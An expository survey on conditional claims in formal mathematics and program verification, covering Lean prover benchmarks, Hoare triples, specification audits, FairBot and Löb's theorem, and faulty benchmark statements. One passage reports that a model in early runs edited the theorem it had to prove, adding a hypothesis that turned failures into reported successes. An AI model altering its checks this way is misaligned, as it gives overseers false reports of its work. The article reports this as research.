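To write this in Lean, the blueprint splits lemma C into seven smaller lemmas. One states that the sum of the squares of some numbers equals the square of their sum minus twice the sum of their pairwise products. Another is the fact about averages. As with the original theorem, LEAP first tries to prove each lemma directly and splits it further if that fails. Proofs of all seven together give a proof of lemma C.

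LEAP records its progress in a graph. A goal may have several alternative sketches, and it is proved once every lemma in any one of them is proved. LEAP rejects any addition that would make a lemma depend on itself. A lemma proved for one sketch can be reused in any other. When Kung and colleagues turned off this reuse, the proportion of olympiad problems solved fell from 83.3% to 73.3% on the easier half of the benchmark and from 56.7% to 40% on the harder half.

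The compiler can accept a sketch that makes no progress, so LEAP uses a language model as a reviewer to judge whether the proposed lemmas are easier to prove than the goal. Kung and colleagues removed this reviewer and ran the system on one hard Putnam problem. It failed eight times, while the full system had solved the problem in two attempts. In one failed run, the model unfolded the definitions in a goal to get a lemma, then folded them back up to get a new lemma identical to the goal. Every step was valid, and the system repeated this loop until its budget ran out. The loop is a clear example of a correct but worthless conditional claim, though a test on one problem can't show how much the reviewer helps in general.

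The full system solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition, using the same Gemini model that had solved none by sampling. The median human entrant scored 2 points out of 120.

### Problems with known solutions

Language models have nearly exhausted the older benchmarks. Leanstral 1.5 solves every problem in miniF2F, which ranges from school exercises to olympiad problems. On PutnamBench, its score depended so heavily on the number of tokens (fragments of text) it could process per attempt that a score on such a benchmark means little without the token limit. Mistral AI gave it eight attempts at each of the 672 problems. It solved 44 with a limit of 50,000 tokens per attempt, 493 with a million and 587 with four million, at a cost of about $4 per problem.

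The system that finished PutnamBench cost far more to run. According to Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026), the prover tried each problem with a limit of $100, then retried the failures with limits of $300 and $1,000, and the last few again with a further $500. The average cost was about $74, including failed attempts, and the most expensive problem cost $1,469. Proofs averaged 924 lines and 2,538 calls to Lean, and one took 37,061 calls. Logical Intelligence had reached 668 solved problems in January, and the last four took until August.

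Putnam problems need ingenuity but little advanced theory. *FormalProofBench* (Ravi, Ying and colleagues, 2026) therefore takes its 200 problems from graduate textbooks and qualifying exams, in subjects such as probability, algebraic geometry and logic. Six experienced Lean users wrote the formal statements, and at least one other person reviewed each statement. The model receives each problem in English and in Lean, and has 40 turns to search Mathlib, run code and submit a proof. In the original tests, Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest, with 33.5%.

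Vals AI now runs a revised version of the benchmark, whose scores aren't comparable with the originals. On October 29, 2026, *ProofBench* (2026) listed four entrants with 100% on its 100 private problems: Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Logical Intelligence's prover. Sonnet averaged 56 cents per problem. The same table allows a fair comparison over time. A February 2026 preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 26% and Gemini 4 Argon scored 99%, both at an average cost of 78 cents per problem.

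Low scores on this table don't always reflect weak mathematics. DeepSeek V4 scored 16% because it usually ran out of its 40 turns before submitting a proof, but nearly every proof it did submit was correct. The conditions also differed between entrants. Logical Intelligence's prover could submit separate helper lemmas, while the general language models had to fit everything into one proof. The prover scored 99% on its first run, with a limit of $75 per problem. Its developer then asked for a second run with a limit of $500, and it solved the remaining problem for $113.

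### Open problems

Testing a model on unsolved problems ensures that it didn't see the solutions in training, as it may have with textbook exercises. Formal proofs let the examiner grade answers that nobody knew beforehand. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) used 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. Researchers at Google DeepMind had earlier used Gemini to select these conjectures and a Gemini-based agent to translate them into Lean. A model could prove either the conjecture or its negation, with a budget of $50 per conjecture.

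Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147 of the conjectures, or 30%. GPT-5.5 settled 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22%. Claude Fable 5 reached 44% on a random subset of 100 conjectures, with a budget of $200 for each. The success rate rose by roughly ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in spending and was still rising at $200.

Many of these conjectures are obscure. One author, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37% of them, and nearly half concern sequences whose encyclopedia entries list no outside literature. Adamczewski also thinks some of the Lean statements are probably wrong, and wrong statements tend to be easier to settle. The score is therefore better for comparing models than for measuring how much mathematics they can do.

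The result is also evidence about how much structure a prover needs. The models had only a command line, a text editor and a tool showing the remaining budget, yet the best one solved more than three times as many conjectures as AlphaProof Nexus, an elaborate DeepMind system that had solved 44 at a similar cost per solution. But AlphaProof Nexus used an older model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the design. Structure helped a great deal when Kung and colleagues compared systems using the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. LEAP solved 83.3% of the easier olympiad problems, while a freer coding agent solved 43.3%. On the sequence conjectures, newer models did no better with a more complex agent or with 476,000 mathematics papers to consult. Perhaps stronger models can plan and divide up the work without a system that forces them to.

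The hardest of these benchmarks, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), uses problems posed by the twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues these problems, had criticized people for measuring AI by the whole catalogue, since many of the problems that AI had solved were forgotten questions with routine answers. For the benchmark, he chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still open in August 2026. A solution to any of them would have deserved a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours.

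In the results published in September 2026, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68, or 3%. It disproved a conjecture about colouring infinite graphs and proved one about the prime factors of sums. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 scored 0%. Fable 5 had solved 44% of the sample of sequence conjectures on a smaller budget, so open problems vary widely in difficulty.

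Further attempts with Astra, under looser conditions and often with more money, brought its total to five solved conjectures. One of the additions was a question Erdős raised in 1931. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 have the property that no two different selections from them have the same sum. Erdős conjectured that any n numbers with this property must include one at least as large as some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that no such fraction exists. The five solutions cost over $220,000 in computing, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run. Another 172 completed attempts at 56 other conjectures solved none of them.

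The problems in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) are being solved quickly. Epoch AI counted 17 of the 68 as solved by October 29, with or without AI. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, an October release of results from an internal model. Those solutions show what AI can now prove, but they aren't benchmark scores because OpenAI's model didn't work under the benchmark's limits.

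### What a fixed statement guarantees

In the booklet example, a model built the assumption about folding into the theorem, where a reader could easily miss it. A benchmark with a fixed statement prevents this. FrontierMath Erdős uses Comparator to check that each submission proves the examiner's statement using no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. If the argument needs a fact that the examiner didn't supply, the model has to prove it. A system like LEAP can temporarily assume lemmas it invents, but the finished proof must include proofs of them all.

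The examiner still has to choose the premises well, and reading them takes some care. One sample problem from FormalProofBench concerns a function μ that assigns a size to sets. The English exercise asks for a proof that μ is countably additive (the size of an endless union of separate sets is the sum of their sizes), given that μ is finitely additive, non-negative and continuous in a certain sense, and that the whole space has finite size. The Lean version lists only additivity and continuity as hypotheses, so a reader who compared just the two lists would think that two premises were missing. Finiteness is covered because the Lean version declares the values of μ to be real numbers, which excludes infinity. Non-negativity is left out, which makes the theorem slightly stronger than the exercise, but it is still true.

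Benchmarks can also contain mistakes. While working on PutnamBench, Logical Intelligence's prover also had the English versions of the problems, and it proposed corrections to 28 faulty Lean statements. The company's staff checked every correction before the benchmark's maintainers accepted them. A person has to recheck the premises whenever a model can change them.

High scores therefore show only that the best models can usually prove a graduate-level theorem that an expert has already stated in Lean. The benchmarks don't test whether a model given a question in ordinary language would choose the right premises and write them all down.

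### What the scores leave out

A formal benchmark gives no credit for a correct argument unless the model writes it in Lean, which can take much more work than finding the argument. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), an OpenAI model settled Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about points in the plane, in 18 pages of prose. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive from first principles a deep theorem that the prose version could cite but Mathlib didn't contain. An AI system with $300 to spend could have the right idea for one of the 68 conjectures and still score nothing.

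Gaps in Mathlib also affect which problems appear in a benchmark. A conjecture is hard to state if Mathlib doesn't define its basic concepts, and Ravi and colleagues included only problems they thought Mathlib could support. Even when a statement is easy to write, its proof may be awkward. LEAP solved every algebra and number theory problem on its olympiad benchmark but only one of the eight harder geometry problems, and geometry is notoriously difficult to formalize in Lean.

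A benchmark can test the translation from prose to Lean separately. Lean's own leaderboard prefers hard theorems that already have a public prose proof, so entrants mainly have to formalize a known argument. A benchmark can also use prose proofs instead of Lean. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a project called First Proof, in which thirty mathematicians refereed 39 prose solutions to unpublished research problems. Referees can accept an argument that cites a theorem missing from Mathlib, and can ask for revisions where Lean's kernel would reject the proof. But their verdicts are partly subjective, and they have to review each new system's solutions from scratch.

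FrontierMath Erdős and OEIS Open also give no credit for conditional results, because they accept only a proof of the conjecture or of its negation. A model would score zero for proving that one of the conjectures implies the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about a simple rule for generating numbers. Mathematicians would often accept that result as the best available answer for the time being, since it would show that proving the conjecture is at least as hard as proving Collatz. A model would also score zero for settling a conjecture by assuming a particular answer to another open problem. Number theorists published such theorems for decades by assuming the Riemann hypothesis.

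Lean can check a reduction like any other theorem, because a reduction is a theorem with an open problem as its hypothesis. Scoring reductions is harder, because every conjecture follows from itself, from a restatement of itself, and from contradictory premises. A grader who gave credit for reductions would need to judge whether the new premise is interesting and whether it is easier than the original conjecture, as LEAP's reviewer tries to do. A small personal project, proving-ground, reports the reductions that models find for open conjectures and the new unproved lemmas they depend on, but gives no partial credit for a reduction.

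This omission matters for anyone who wants conditional claims from a model. When a system like LEAP reaches its spending limit halfway through a proof, the benchmark records only a failure. The system may still have several sketches that the compiler has accepted, each showing that the theorem follows from a short list of unproved lemmas. A mathematician might be able to prove those lemmas, or show that one of them is false.

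## Conditional proofs about programs

To prove that a program works is usually to prove a conditional claim, because few programs work on every input. For example, looking up a name by repeatedly halving a list works only if the list is in alphabetical order. Someone who proves this program correct takes the order as a premise, and anyone who uses the program has to make sure the list is sorted.

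Computer scientists write these claims as *Hoare triples*:

{P} C {Q}

Here C is a piece of code, P is its *precondition* and Q is its *postcondition*. The triple means that if P holds before C runs, and C finishes, then Q holds afterwards. Tony Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969) introduced the idea, along with axioms and rules of inference for proving properties of programs. Verifying a large program consists largely of proving such claims about its pieces and combining them. Each piece's postcondition is proved from its precondition, then used to prove the precondition of the next piece. The user has to ensure only the preconditions at the very start.

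The condition "and C finishes" is easy to overlook. Manna and Pnueli (1973), in *Axiomatic Approach to Total Correctness of Programs*, call a program "partially correct" if it gives correct results whenever it terminates. A program that runs forever is therefore partially correct for any postcondition. Manna and Pnueli also describe a way to prove termination.

### A precondition that is too strong

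This code divides one whole number, a, by another, b, by repeated subtraction:

```
q := 0
r := a
while r ≥ b:
    r := r − b
    q := q + 1
```

The postcondition is that a = q × b + r and 0 ≤ r < b. Dividing 17 by 5, for instance, gives q = 3 and r = 2.

To prove it, we look for a statement that is true every time the program reaches the top of the loop. We can use "a = q × b + r, and r is not negative". It holds at the start if a is not negative, since q is 0 and r is a. Each pass takes b away from r and adds 1 to q, which leaves q × b + r unchanged, and r can't become negative because the loop runs only when r is at least b. When the loop stops, r is less than b. The triple therefore holds with the precondition a ≥ 0.

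The proof doesn't require b to be positive. If b is 0, the loop subtracts zero forever, and the triple holds because the code never finishes. Proving termination requires the extra precondition b > 0, which makes r shrink on every pass.

Now suppose that a model has to supply the precondition as well as the code and the proof, and it chooses a < b. The loop is no longer needed, as this Lean version shows:

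```lean
def divide (a b : Nat) : Nat × Nat := (0, a)

theorem divide_correct (a b : Nat) (h : a < b) :
    a = (divide a b).1 * b + (divide a b).2 ∧ (divide a b).2 < b := by
  simp [divide, h]
```

Lean accepts the proof, although the program always returns quotient 0 and remainder a. The numbers 3 and 5 satisfy the theorem's premise, so the theorem isn't vacuous, and the usual check of giving one such case doesn't reveal the problem. The proof is worthless because the premise excludes every division whose quotient isn't 0.

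A stronger precondition never invalidates a triple, just as an extra premise never invalidates a derivation. A prover that is free to choose the precondition can therefore always make its task easier by strengthening it, which leaves the user with a weaker guarantee. A precondition that is too weak is easier to notice, because there may be no correct program, and then every attempt at a proof will fail.

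### How well models write specifications

A *specification* states formally what a program must do, including its preconditions. *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can write one. Each of its 161 short programming problems has an English description and a human-written reference specification in Lean. The model writes its own specification from the English, proves it equivalent to the reference, writes the program, and proves that the program meets the reference. The best systems in 2025 completed all four steps for one of the problems.

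Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, repeated the test with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and the open-weight model Kimi K2.5. Each ran as an agent that could compile Lean code and search Lean's library, and had far more time than the ten minutes allowed in 2025. The best model completed 59 problems under the benchmark's own rules.

Much of the remaining difficulty came from the benchmark. The audit found errors in 80 of the 161 reference specifications, and the benchmark's creators reviewed and accepted every finding. In 15 problems, the specification contained "P and Q" where its author meant "if P then Q", with P a condition on the input. Such a specification requires P to be true of every input instead of assuming it, so no program can satisfy the specification for an input that violates P. Another 12 lacked a pair of parentheses. Lean parses `P ∧ Q → R` as "if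 P and Q, then R", which is weaker than "P, and if Q then R".

Because so many references were faulty, Sosso and colleagues judged the models' specifications by two standards. They counted a specification as *accepted* if the agent proved it equivalent to the reference and Lean confirmed the proof. They counted it as *valid* if the agent attempting that proof concluded that the specification was a defensible reading of the English, even if it differed from the reference or the reference was wrong. The table counts a problem if any run succeeded. Each model had two runs, and Claude had a third on only the 105 problems it hadn't matched in the second.

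| Model | Valid, of 161 | Accepted, of 161 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 159 (98.8%) | 67 (41.6%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 150 (93.2%) | 60 (37.3%) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 140 (87.0%) | 46 (28.6%) |

The "accepted" figures are too low, because a correct specification can't be equivalent to a wrong reference, and because English often allows several readings. One problem requires dates in the form mm-dd-yyyy without making clear whether a single-digit month is allowed. The "valid" figures are probably a little too high, because they depend on the judgment of a fresh copy of the model that wrote the specification. The researchers inspected Claude's verdicts and found them well argued, but the outside review covered only the verdicts on the benchmark. When Claude later wrote programs for its own specifications, it sometimes found defects that the earlier comparison had missed.

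About half of the recorded differences between two defensible specifications were disagreements about preconditions, meaning the limits of the allowed input. On the first run, Claude's specifications were usually stricter than the reference. For example, they specified what should happen on inputs that the reference ignored. GPT-5.4's were more often looser. Asking Claude to list every admissible reading hardly helped. It wrote 290 candidates for 105 problems and matched the reference on 11 of them.

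A checked proof that two specifications are equivalent can be vacuous. The benchmark's theorem states that any program meeting one specification on all inputs also meets the other on all inputs, and vice versa. If no program can meet either specification, the theorem is true regardless of what the specifications require. Claude proved two such equivalences. Sosso and colleagues suggest requiring a working program for each specification to show that it can be met.

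### How well models write programs and proofs

On the 78 problems with a correct reference specification and no other defect, GPT-5.4 wrote a program and proved it correct for 72, Claude for 70 and Kimi for 53. When Claude wrote its own specifications, it produced both a valid specification and a program proved correct for 151 of the 157 feasible problems.

Claude also proved programs correct on 34 of the 81 problems with a faulty reference or helper definition. These proofs are valid, but they don't establish what the English description asked for. Faults that made a specification too weak were the easiest to miss. Claude produced a proof for 13 of the 17 problems with such faults, and for 21 of the other 64.

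No model output could have solved four of the problems. One requires a root of a polynomial but omits the premise that the polynomial has a rational root, and some polynomials, such as x³ − 2, have none. Another involves the Collatz sequence, and proving a solution correct would essentially require proving the Collatz conjecture. A Hoare triple for a simple loop would avoid that difficulty because it covers only the runs that finish.

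The overly strong precondition occurred in practice with Kimi. In early runs, the model often edited parts of the file it was supposed to leave alone, for instance by adding a hypothesis to the theorem it had to prove. Some of these edits turned failures into reported successes. The researchers then added a check that restored the original text and reported the mistake to the model.

In the MIT thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Yao (2026) avoids the problem of writing specifications by supplying them to the model. Yao took 423 problems from a larger benchmark and left out several groups, including CLEVER's, whose specifications came from informal sources or partly from code scraped from GitHub. The model only filled gaps in a fixed file, and the software rejected submissions that contained `sorry`, a new axiom or certain other ways to bypass the proof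 checker.

GPT-5.4 solved 24.6% of these problems when it had five attempts, did not reason before each answer and could not search Lean's library. With reasoning, a continuing conversation and a search tool, it solved 60.3% within ten calls to the model and 95.0% within 50. Since Yao changed all three conditions together, the results don't show which mattered most. Progress was uneven on the 62 hardest problems, which concern arithmetic on very large numbers. The model had solved 20 after 20 calls, 42 after 30 and 54 after 50. Yao suggests that it may have kept pursuing its first strategy for many turns before trying a better one. Tree search used fewer tokens than the simple loop on medium-difficulty problems but did worse on the hardest ones.

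GPT-5.4 could satisfy 95% of the supplied specifications, but some of those specifications may be wrong. A language model had translated 234 of the specifications from other verification languages. The other 189 came from the Verina benchmark, in which preliminary experiments by Sosso and colleagues had found six faulty entries.

### FairBot

A program can also search for proofs about another program and act on what it finds. The standard setting is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets −1. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

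In a variant of the game, each player submits a program that can read the other's source code before choosing. If both players submit the same program, written to cooperate only with exact copies of itself, the two programs cooperate. But Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that this fails if the two programs differ by even a comment.

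In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bárász, Christiano and colleagues (2014) proposed FairBot, a program whose choice depends on what its opponent does and not on how the opponent's code is written. FairBot searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates with it, and cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The proofs are in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers, which can describe programs and proofs by encoding them as numbers. As long as these axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

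FairBot cooperates when it plays against itself, even though each copy seems to be waiting for a proof about the other. Here φ stands for "FairBot cooperates with FairBot" and □φ for "φ has a proof in Peano arithmetic".

1. Suppose □φ.
2. FairBot's search will then find a proof that its opponent cooperates.
3. FairBot's code makes it cooperate when it finds such a proof, so φ is true.
4. Discharging the assumption gives □φ → φ. Peano arithmetic can prove this conditional itself, because the argument only follows the code.
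5. Löb's theorem says that if Peano arithmetic proves □φ → φ, it also proves φ.
6. A proof of φ therefore exists, both copies find it, and both cooperate.

Step 4 is a conditional claim whose premise nobody has established. Normally we would have to prove □φ separately before we could use it, but Löb's theorem makes that unnecessary. The proof of the theorem uses a sentence ψ that amounts to "if this sentence has a proof, then φ":

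```
1.   ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ)         by the construction of ψ
2.   □ψ → □(□ψ → φ)       from line 1
3.   □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ)      from line 2, by modus ponens inside □
4.   □ψ → □□ψ             a proof of ψ can be checked in arithmetic
5.   □ψ → □φ              lines 3 and 4
6.   □φ → φ               the theorem's premise
7.   □ψ → φ               lines 5 and 6
8.   ψ                    lines 1 and 7
9.   □ψ                   lines 1 to 8 amount to a proof of ψ
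10.  φ                    lines 7 and 9
```

Line 6 isn't available for most statements, because arithmetic can't generally prove that whatever it proves is true, obvious as this may seem. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) explains that if φ is a contradiction, Löb's theorem becomes Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the result that Peano arithmetic can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. For FairBot, line 6 follows from its code, which makes φ true whenever a proof of φ exists.

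The original FairBot may search forever. Critch's version stops after checking all proofs up to some length k, and two copies of it still cooperate if k is large enough.

### The Lean formalization

In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) formalize this theory in Lean. Their name for the length-limited FairBot is DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". The researchers designed the definitions and theorem statements, and agents built on Claude models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of Lean in about two months. A reader has to trust only the Lean kernel, an existing library of formal logic and ten definitions.

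Levine says the project has an automated pipeline that writes the cooperation proofs for pairs of programs. Duclaux and colleagues report that people wrote some of these proofs and that a language-model agent, which checks its work with Lean's kernel, wrote others. Each result must follow a fixed template that names the two programs, their actions and the proof lengths for which the result holds. The build process enforces the template, so an agent can't finish a difficult case by proving a different statement.

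The first 23,000 lines proved the length-limited version of Löb's theorem, and DupocBot's cooperation with itself, on the assumption that, roughly, if a statement has a short proof, then there is also a reasonably short proof that it has one. Proving this assumption took another 96,000 lines, after which both results held unconditionally. The results still don't give a specific value of k that is large enough for cooperation, and Levine lists finding one as an open problem.

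The project also settled a published open problem about DupocBot and its mirror image, CupodBot, which cooperates unless it proves that its opponent defects. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns one program into the other. In the formal system that Duclaux and colleagues chose, the same swap turns any proof into a valid proof of equal length. The two programs must therefore choose opposite actions against each other. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and CupodBot cooperates.

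Of the 78 pairings among 12 programs, 69 have definite results. The results for the other nine are conditional theorems, which give one outcome if a certain proof of length at most k exists and another if it doesn't. In one such case, a program cooperates only because its own search has failed, and its opponent needs a short proof of that failure. Nobody knows whether a short enough proof exists. Duclaux and colleagues normally report the outcome that holds if no such proof exists, and they repeat their analysis for the other case.

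Some programs in this field search for a proof of a conditional. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) describes one that cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. A related program, DIMCID, defects if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's defection. Duclaux and colleagues proved that, for large enough k, DIMCID defects against every program, contrary to an earlier paper, which stated that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates. A proof that DIMCID defects would also prove the conditional, since its premise would be false, and finding a proof of the conditional makes DIMCID defect. By Löb's theorem, DIMCID therefore defects, whatever its opponent does.

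### The five-and-ten problem

The same thing can happen to an agent with nobody to play against. *Embedded Agency*, a survey of problems with agents that are part of the world they reason about, describes an agent that can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the agent a procedure like this one:

```
search for a proof of a statement of the form
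    "if the agent takes $5 it gets x, and
     if the agent takes $10 it gets y"
if the search finds one with x greater than y, take $5
otherwise take $10
```

If its proof search is long enough, the agent takes $5, even though it gets whatever it takes. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes $5 it gets $5, and if the agent takes $10 it gets $0". Suppose P has a proof. The search finds that proof or another that leads the agent to take $5. The first half of P is then true because the agent gets $5, and the second half is true because the agent doesn't take $10. So if P has a proof, P is true. The agent's formal system can prove this, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove P, and the agent therefore finds a proof and takes $5.

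*Embedded Agency* calls this a *spurious proof*. A proof checker would be right to accept it, since "if the agent takes $10 it gets $0" is a true material conditional, but the proof is useless for deciding what to do. The usual safeguard against vacuous claims doesn't help. Because there is no case in which the agent takes $10, the safeguard would reject both this claim and the sensible claim that the agent gets $10 if it takes $10.

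An outsider could exploit an agent that acts on proofs about its own behaviour. According to *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020), such a proof commits the agent to an action, whether the agent finds the proof itself or an adversary supplies it.

One repair is to look for short proofs first and take the better action according to the first proof found. This works in the simple case, because it is easy to prove that taking $10 yields $10. But if the payoff rule is replaced by an equivalent one that is much harder to work out, the spurious proof can be the shorter one.

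The problem of conditioning on something impossible also arises when probabilities replace proofs. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) notes that an agent with an accurate enough description of itself and its surroundings gives zero probability to actions it won't take, so probabilities conditional on those actions are undefined. If the agent is slightly uncertain about what it will do, these probabilities are defined but may still not be sensible. In an example from *Embedded Agency*, an agent is confident that it will take the left path unless a cosmic ray damages its circuits. It expects going right to be disastrous, because it would go right only if it were damaged.

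The agent could instead try every action occasionally. Over many similar games it can learn what each action leads to, but this doesn't help with a decision that comes up only once.

A more direct repair is called "playing chicken with the universe". Before doing anything else, the agent searches for a proof that it won't take $10, and takes $10 if it finds one. It does the same for $5. Suppose the agent's formal system could prove "if the agent takes $10, it gets $0". The payoff rule implies that the agent gets $10 if it takes $10, so together the two conditionals would prove that it doesn't take $10. With a long enough search, the agent would find that proof and take $10, which would make the proof's conclusion false. So if the system proves only true statements, it can't prove the spurious conditional.

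This blocks the original paradox, but *two issues with playing chicken with the universe* calls it a hack because the method never defines what "if the agent took $10" ought to mean. One of its examples adds a reliable predictor that has already predicted the agent will take $5. Supposing that the agent takes $10 implies that the predictor foresaw $10, which contradicts its actual prediction.

The agent could also judge each action by imagining itself replaced by a program that always takes that action. A program that always takes $10 gets $10, so the five-and-ten problem disappears. But this method can give wrong answers when other programs read the agent's code. Bárász and colleagues describe a program called PrudentBot that cooperates with FairBot but defects against a program that always cooperates. When FairBot plays PrudentBot, both cooperate and FairBot gets 2. Replacing FairBot with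 a program that always cooperates would make PrudentBot defect, so the method would wrongly predict that FairBot gets −1 by cooperating.

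## Audits of formal statements and proof checkers

A kernel correctly accepts both spurious proofs and correct proofs of mistranslated theorems. To catch a mistranslation, someone has to compare the formal statement with the claim it is meant to express. Ammanamanchi and colleagues did this for five benchmarks that developers use to test provers: miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMATH, CombiBench and ProverBench. Because other groups have copied, ported and corrected these benchmarks, the audit covered 13 versions, with 10,318 problems in total.

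The auditors' software reported 4,833 findings. Most are warnings, for instance that a statement divides by a number that might be zero. The auditors count 398 findings as mechanically certified faults. (One passage in the paper gives 399, but the counts for the 13 versions add up to 398.) A fault that appears in four versions of miniF2F counts four times, so neither total is an error rate. Half of the certified faults, 199, are axioms in ProverBench's files. A prover can cite such an axiom instead of proving anything, but the axiom may well be true. Another 79 are counterexamples, specific values for which a supposed theorem fails.

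Ammanamanchi and colleagues sort faults by where they arise:

| Kind of fault | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Specification | The Lean statement leaves out a condition or part of the question |
| Formalization | The Lean statement mistranslates the problem, or its premises conflict |
| Domain and definition | The Lean statement uses the wrong kind of number or the wrong library concept |
| Lean encoding | A Lean convention, such as 2 − 3 = 0, changes the meaning |
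| Evaluation | The scoring software accepts something that doesn't prove the statement |
| Maintenance | The original problem is wrong, or a later version changes it |

### Missing premises

Leaving out a premise makes a theorem stronger, and the stronger theorem may be false. In one CombiBench problem, the task is to prove that if the midpoint of every pair of 997 points in the plane is coloured red, there are at least 1,991 red points. An early Lean version didn't require the points to be distinct. If all 997 are in the same place, there is only one midpoint, so no prover could have proved that version.

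In the audit's main example of a missing premise, the omission is harmless. The example is a ProofNet exercise about a linear map T from a finite-dimensional vector space V to another vector space. The null space of T is the set of vectors that T sends to zero. The task is to prove that V has a subspace U that shares only the zero vector with the null space and that T maps onto the full range of T. For instance, if T projects the plane onto its horizontal axis, the null space is the vertical axis and U can be the horizontal axis.

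The Lean version doesn't require V to be finite-dimensional. The theorem is true without this premise, although Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that it is needed. The axiom of choice, one of Lean's three standard axioms, implies that every subspace of any vector space has a complement. A complement is a second subspace that shares only the zero vector with the first, such that every vector v is a sum n + u with n in the first and u in the second. If U is a complement of the null space, then T(v) = T(n) + T(u) = T(u), so T maps U onto its whole range. The omission changes the exercise, since a student would normally use a finite basis, but a proof of the Lean version also proves the original.

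Omitting a condition from the conclusion instead makes a theorem weaker. Another ProofNet exercise is to prove that a group with 312 elements has a certain kind of subgroup for some prime p that divides 312. The Lean version lets p be any number, so choosing p = 1 makes the proof trivial. Ammanamanchi and colleagues class both kinds of omission as specification errors and describe the resulting statements as weaker than intended. This description fits the group exercise, but a theorem that has lost a premise is stronger than intended.

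### Contradictory premises

A CombiBench problem about infinite repeating words shows how easily premises can conflict. The word abababab… repeats every two letters, and also every four, so its minimal period is 2. The problem supposes that a word W has minimal period N, where N is greater than 2. An early Lean version expressed "minimal" with this hypothesis:

```lean
(hW' : ∀ N' < N, ¬ Function.Periodic W N')
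```

The hypothesis is that no number smaller than N is a period of W. But 0 is smaller than N, and shifting a word by zero letters leaves it unchanged, so in Lean, 0 is a period of every word. No word satisfies the hypothesis, so the theorem is vacuous. A model proved it without any combinatorics by applying the hypothesis to 0 and deriving a contradiction, from which the required conclusion follows. Also requiring 0 < N' fixes the statement, and CombiBench now has a corrected version.

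A FormalMATH problem went wrong in a similar way. Its premise is that for every positive n, the sum of a sequence's terms a_d over the divisors d of n is 2ⁿ. The Lean version left out "positive". Lean's library treats the set of divisors of 0 as empty, so for n = 0 the premise requires an empty sum, which is 0, to equal 2⁰ = 1.

### Lean's conventions

Functions in Lean usually return a value for every input, even where a mathematician would call the result undefined. For natural numbers, 2 − 3 is 0. Dividing by zero and taking the square root of a negative real number also give 0. These conventions cause no contradiction, but they can make a statement that looks right mean something else.

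FormalMATH problem 5164 defines M as the set of numbers a² + 1 and N as the set of numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. Since b² − 4b + 5 equals (b − 2)² + 1, N is {1, 2, 5, 10, …}. M is {2, 5, 10, …}, so M is a proper subset of N, as the problem claims. The Lean version uses natural numbers, which can't be negative. When b is 1, 2 or 3, b² − 4b would be negative, so Lean replaces it with 0 and the formula gives 5. N therefore becomes {5, 10, 17, …}, which no longer contains 2, so N is a proper subset of M and the Lean theorem is false.

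A library's conventions can also remove a premise that a mathematician would infer from the wording. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) asked a model to translate into Lean the claim that a nonempty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. To a mathematician, "closed under inverses" implies that every matrix in the set has an inverse. Lean's library, however, assigns the zero matrix as the "inverse" of any matrix that has none. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every hypothesis of the translation but doesn't contain the identity. Three human reviewers gave this translation 10, 5 and 2 points out of 10, so even experts can miss a lost premise.

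### Effects on scores

To see how faults affect scores, Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 problems that certified faults had made unprovable. Two small provers had solved none of the originals. After the corrections, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two, so the faults had lowered both provers' scores.

Some errors in formal statements lower provers' scores, but statements that are too weak raise them. ProofNet#, a corrected edition of ProofNet, repairs many of these weak statements, and the provers Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested solved a smaller share of it than of the original. Because the two effects can partly cancel, a benchmark's overall score gives little indication of how many of its statements are wrong.

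A surprisingly easy proof can reveal a fault in the statement being proved. Aristotle, a proving system from the company Harmonic, solved a weaker version of Erdős problem 124 than Erdős intended. Nobody had noticed the difference until the system found a trivial proof.

### How well software and models detect faults

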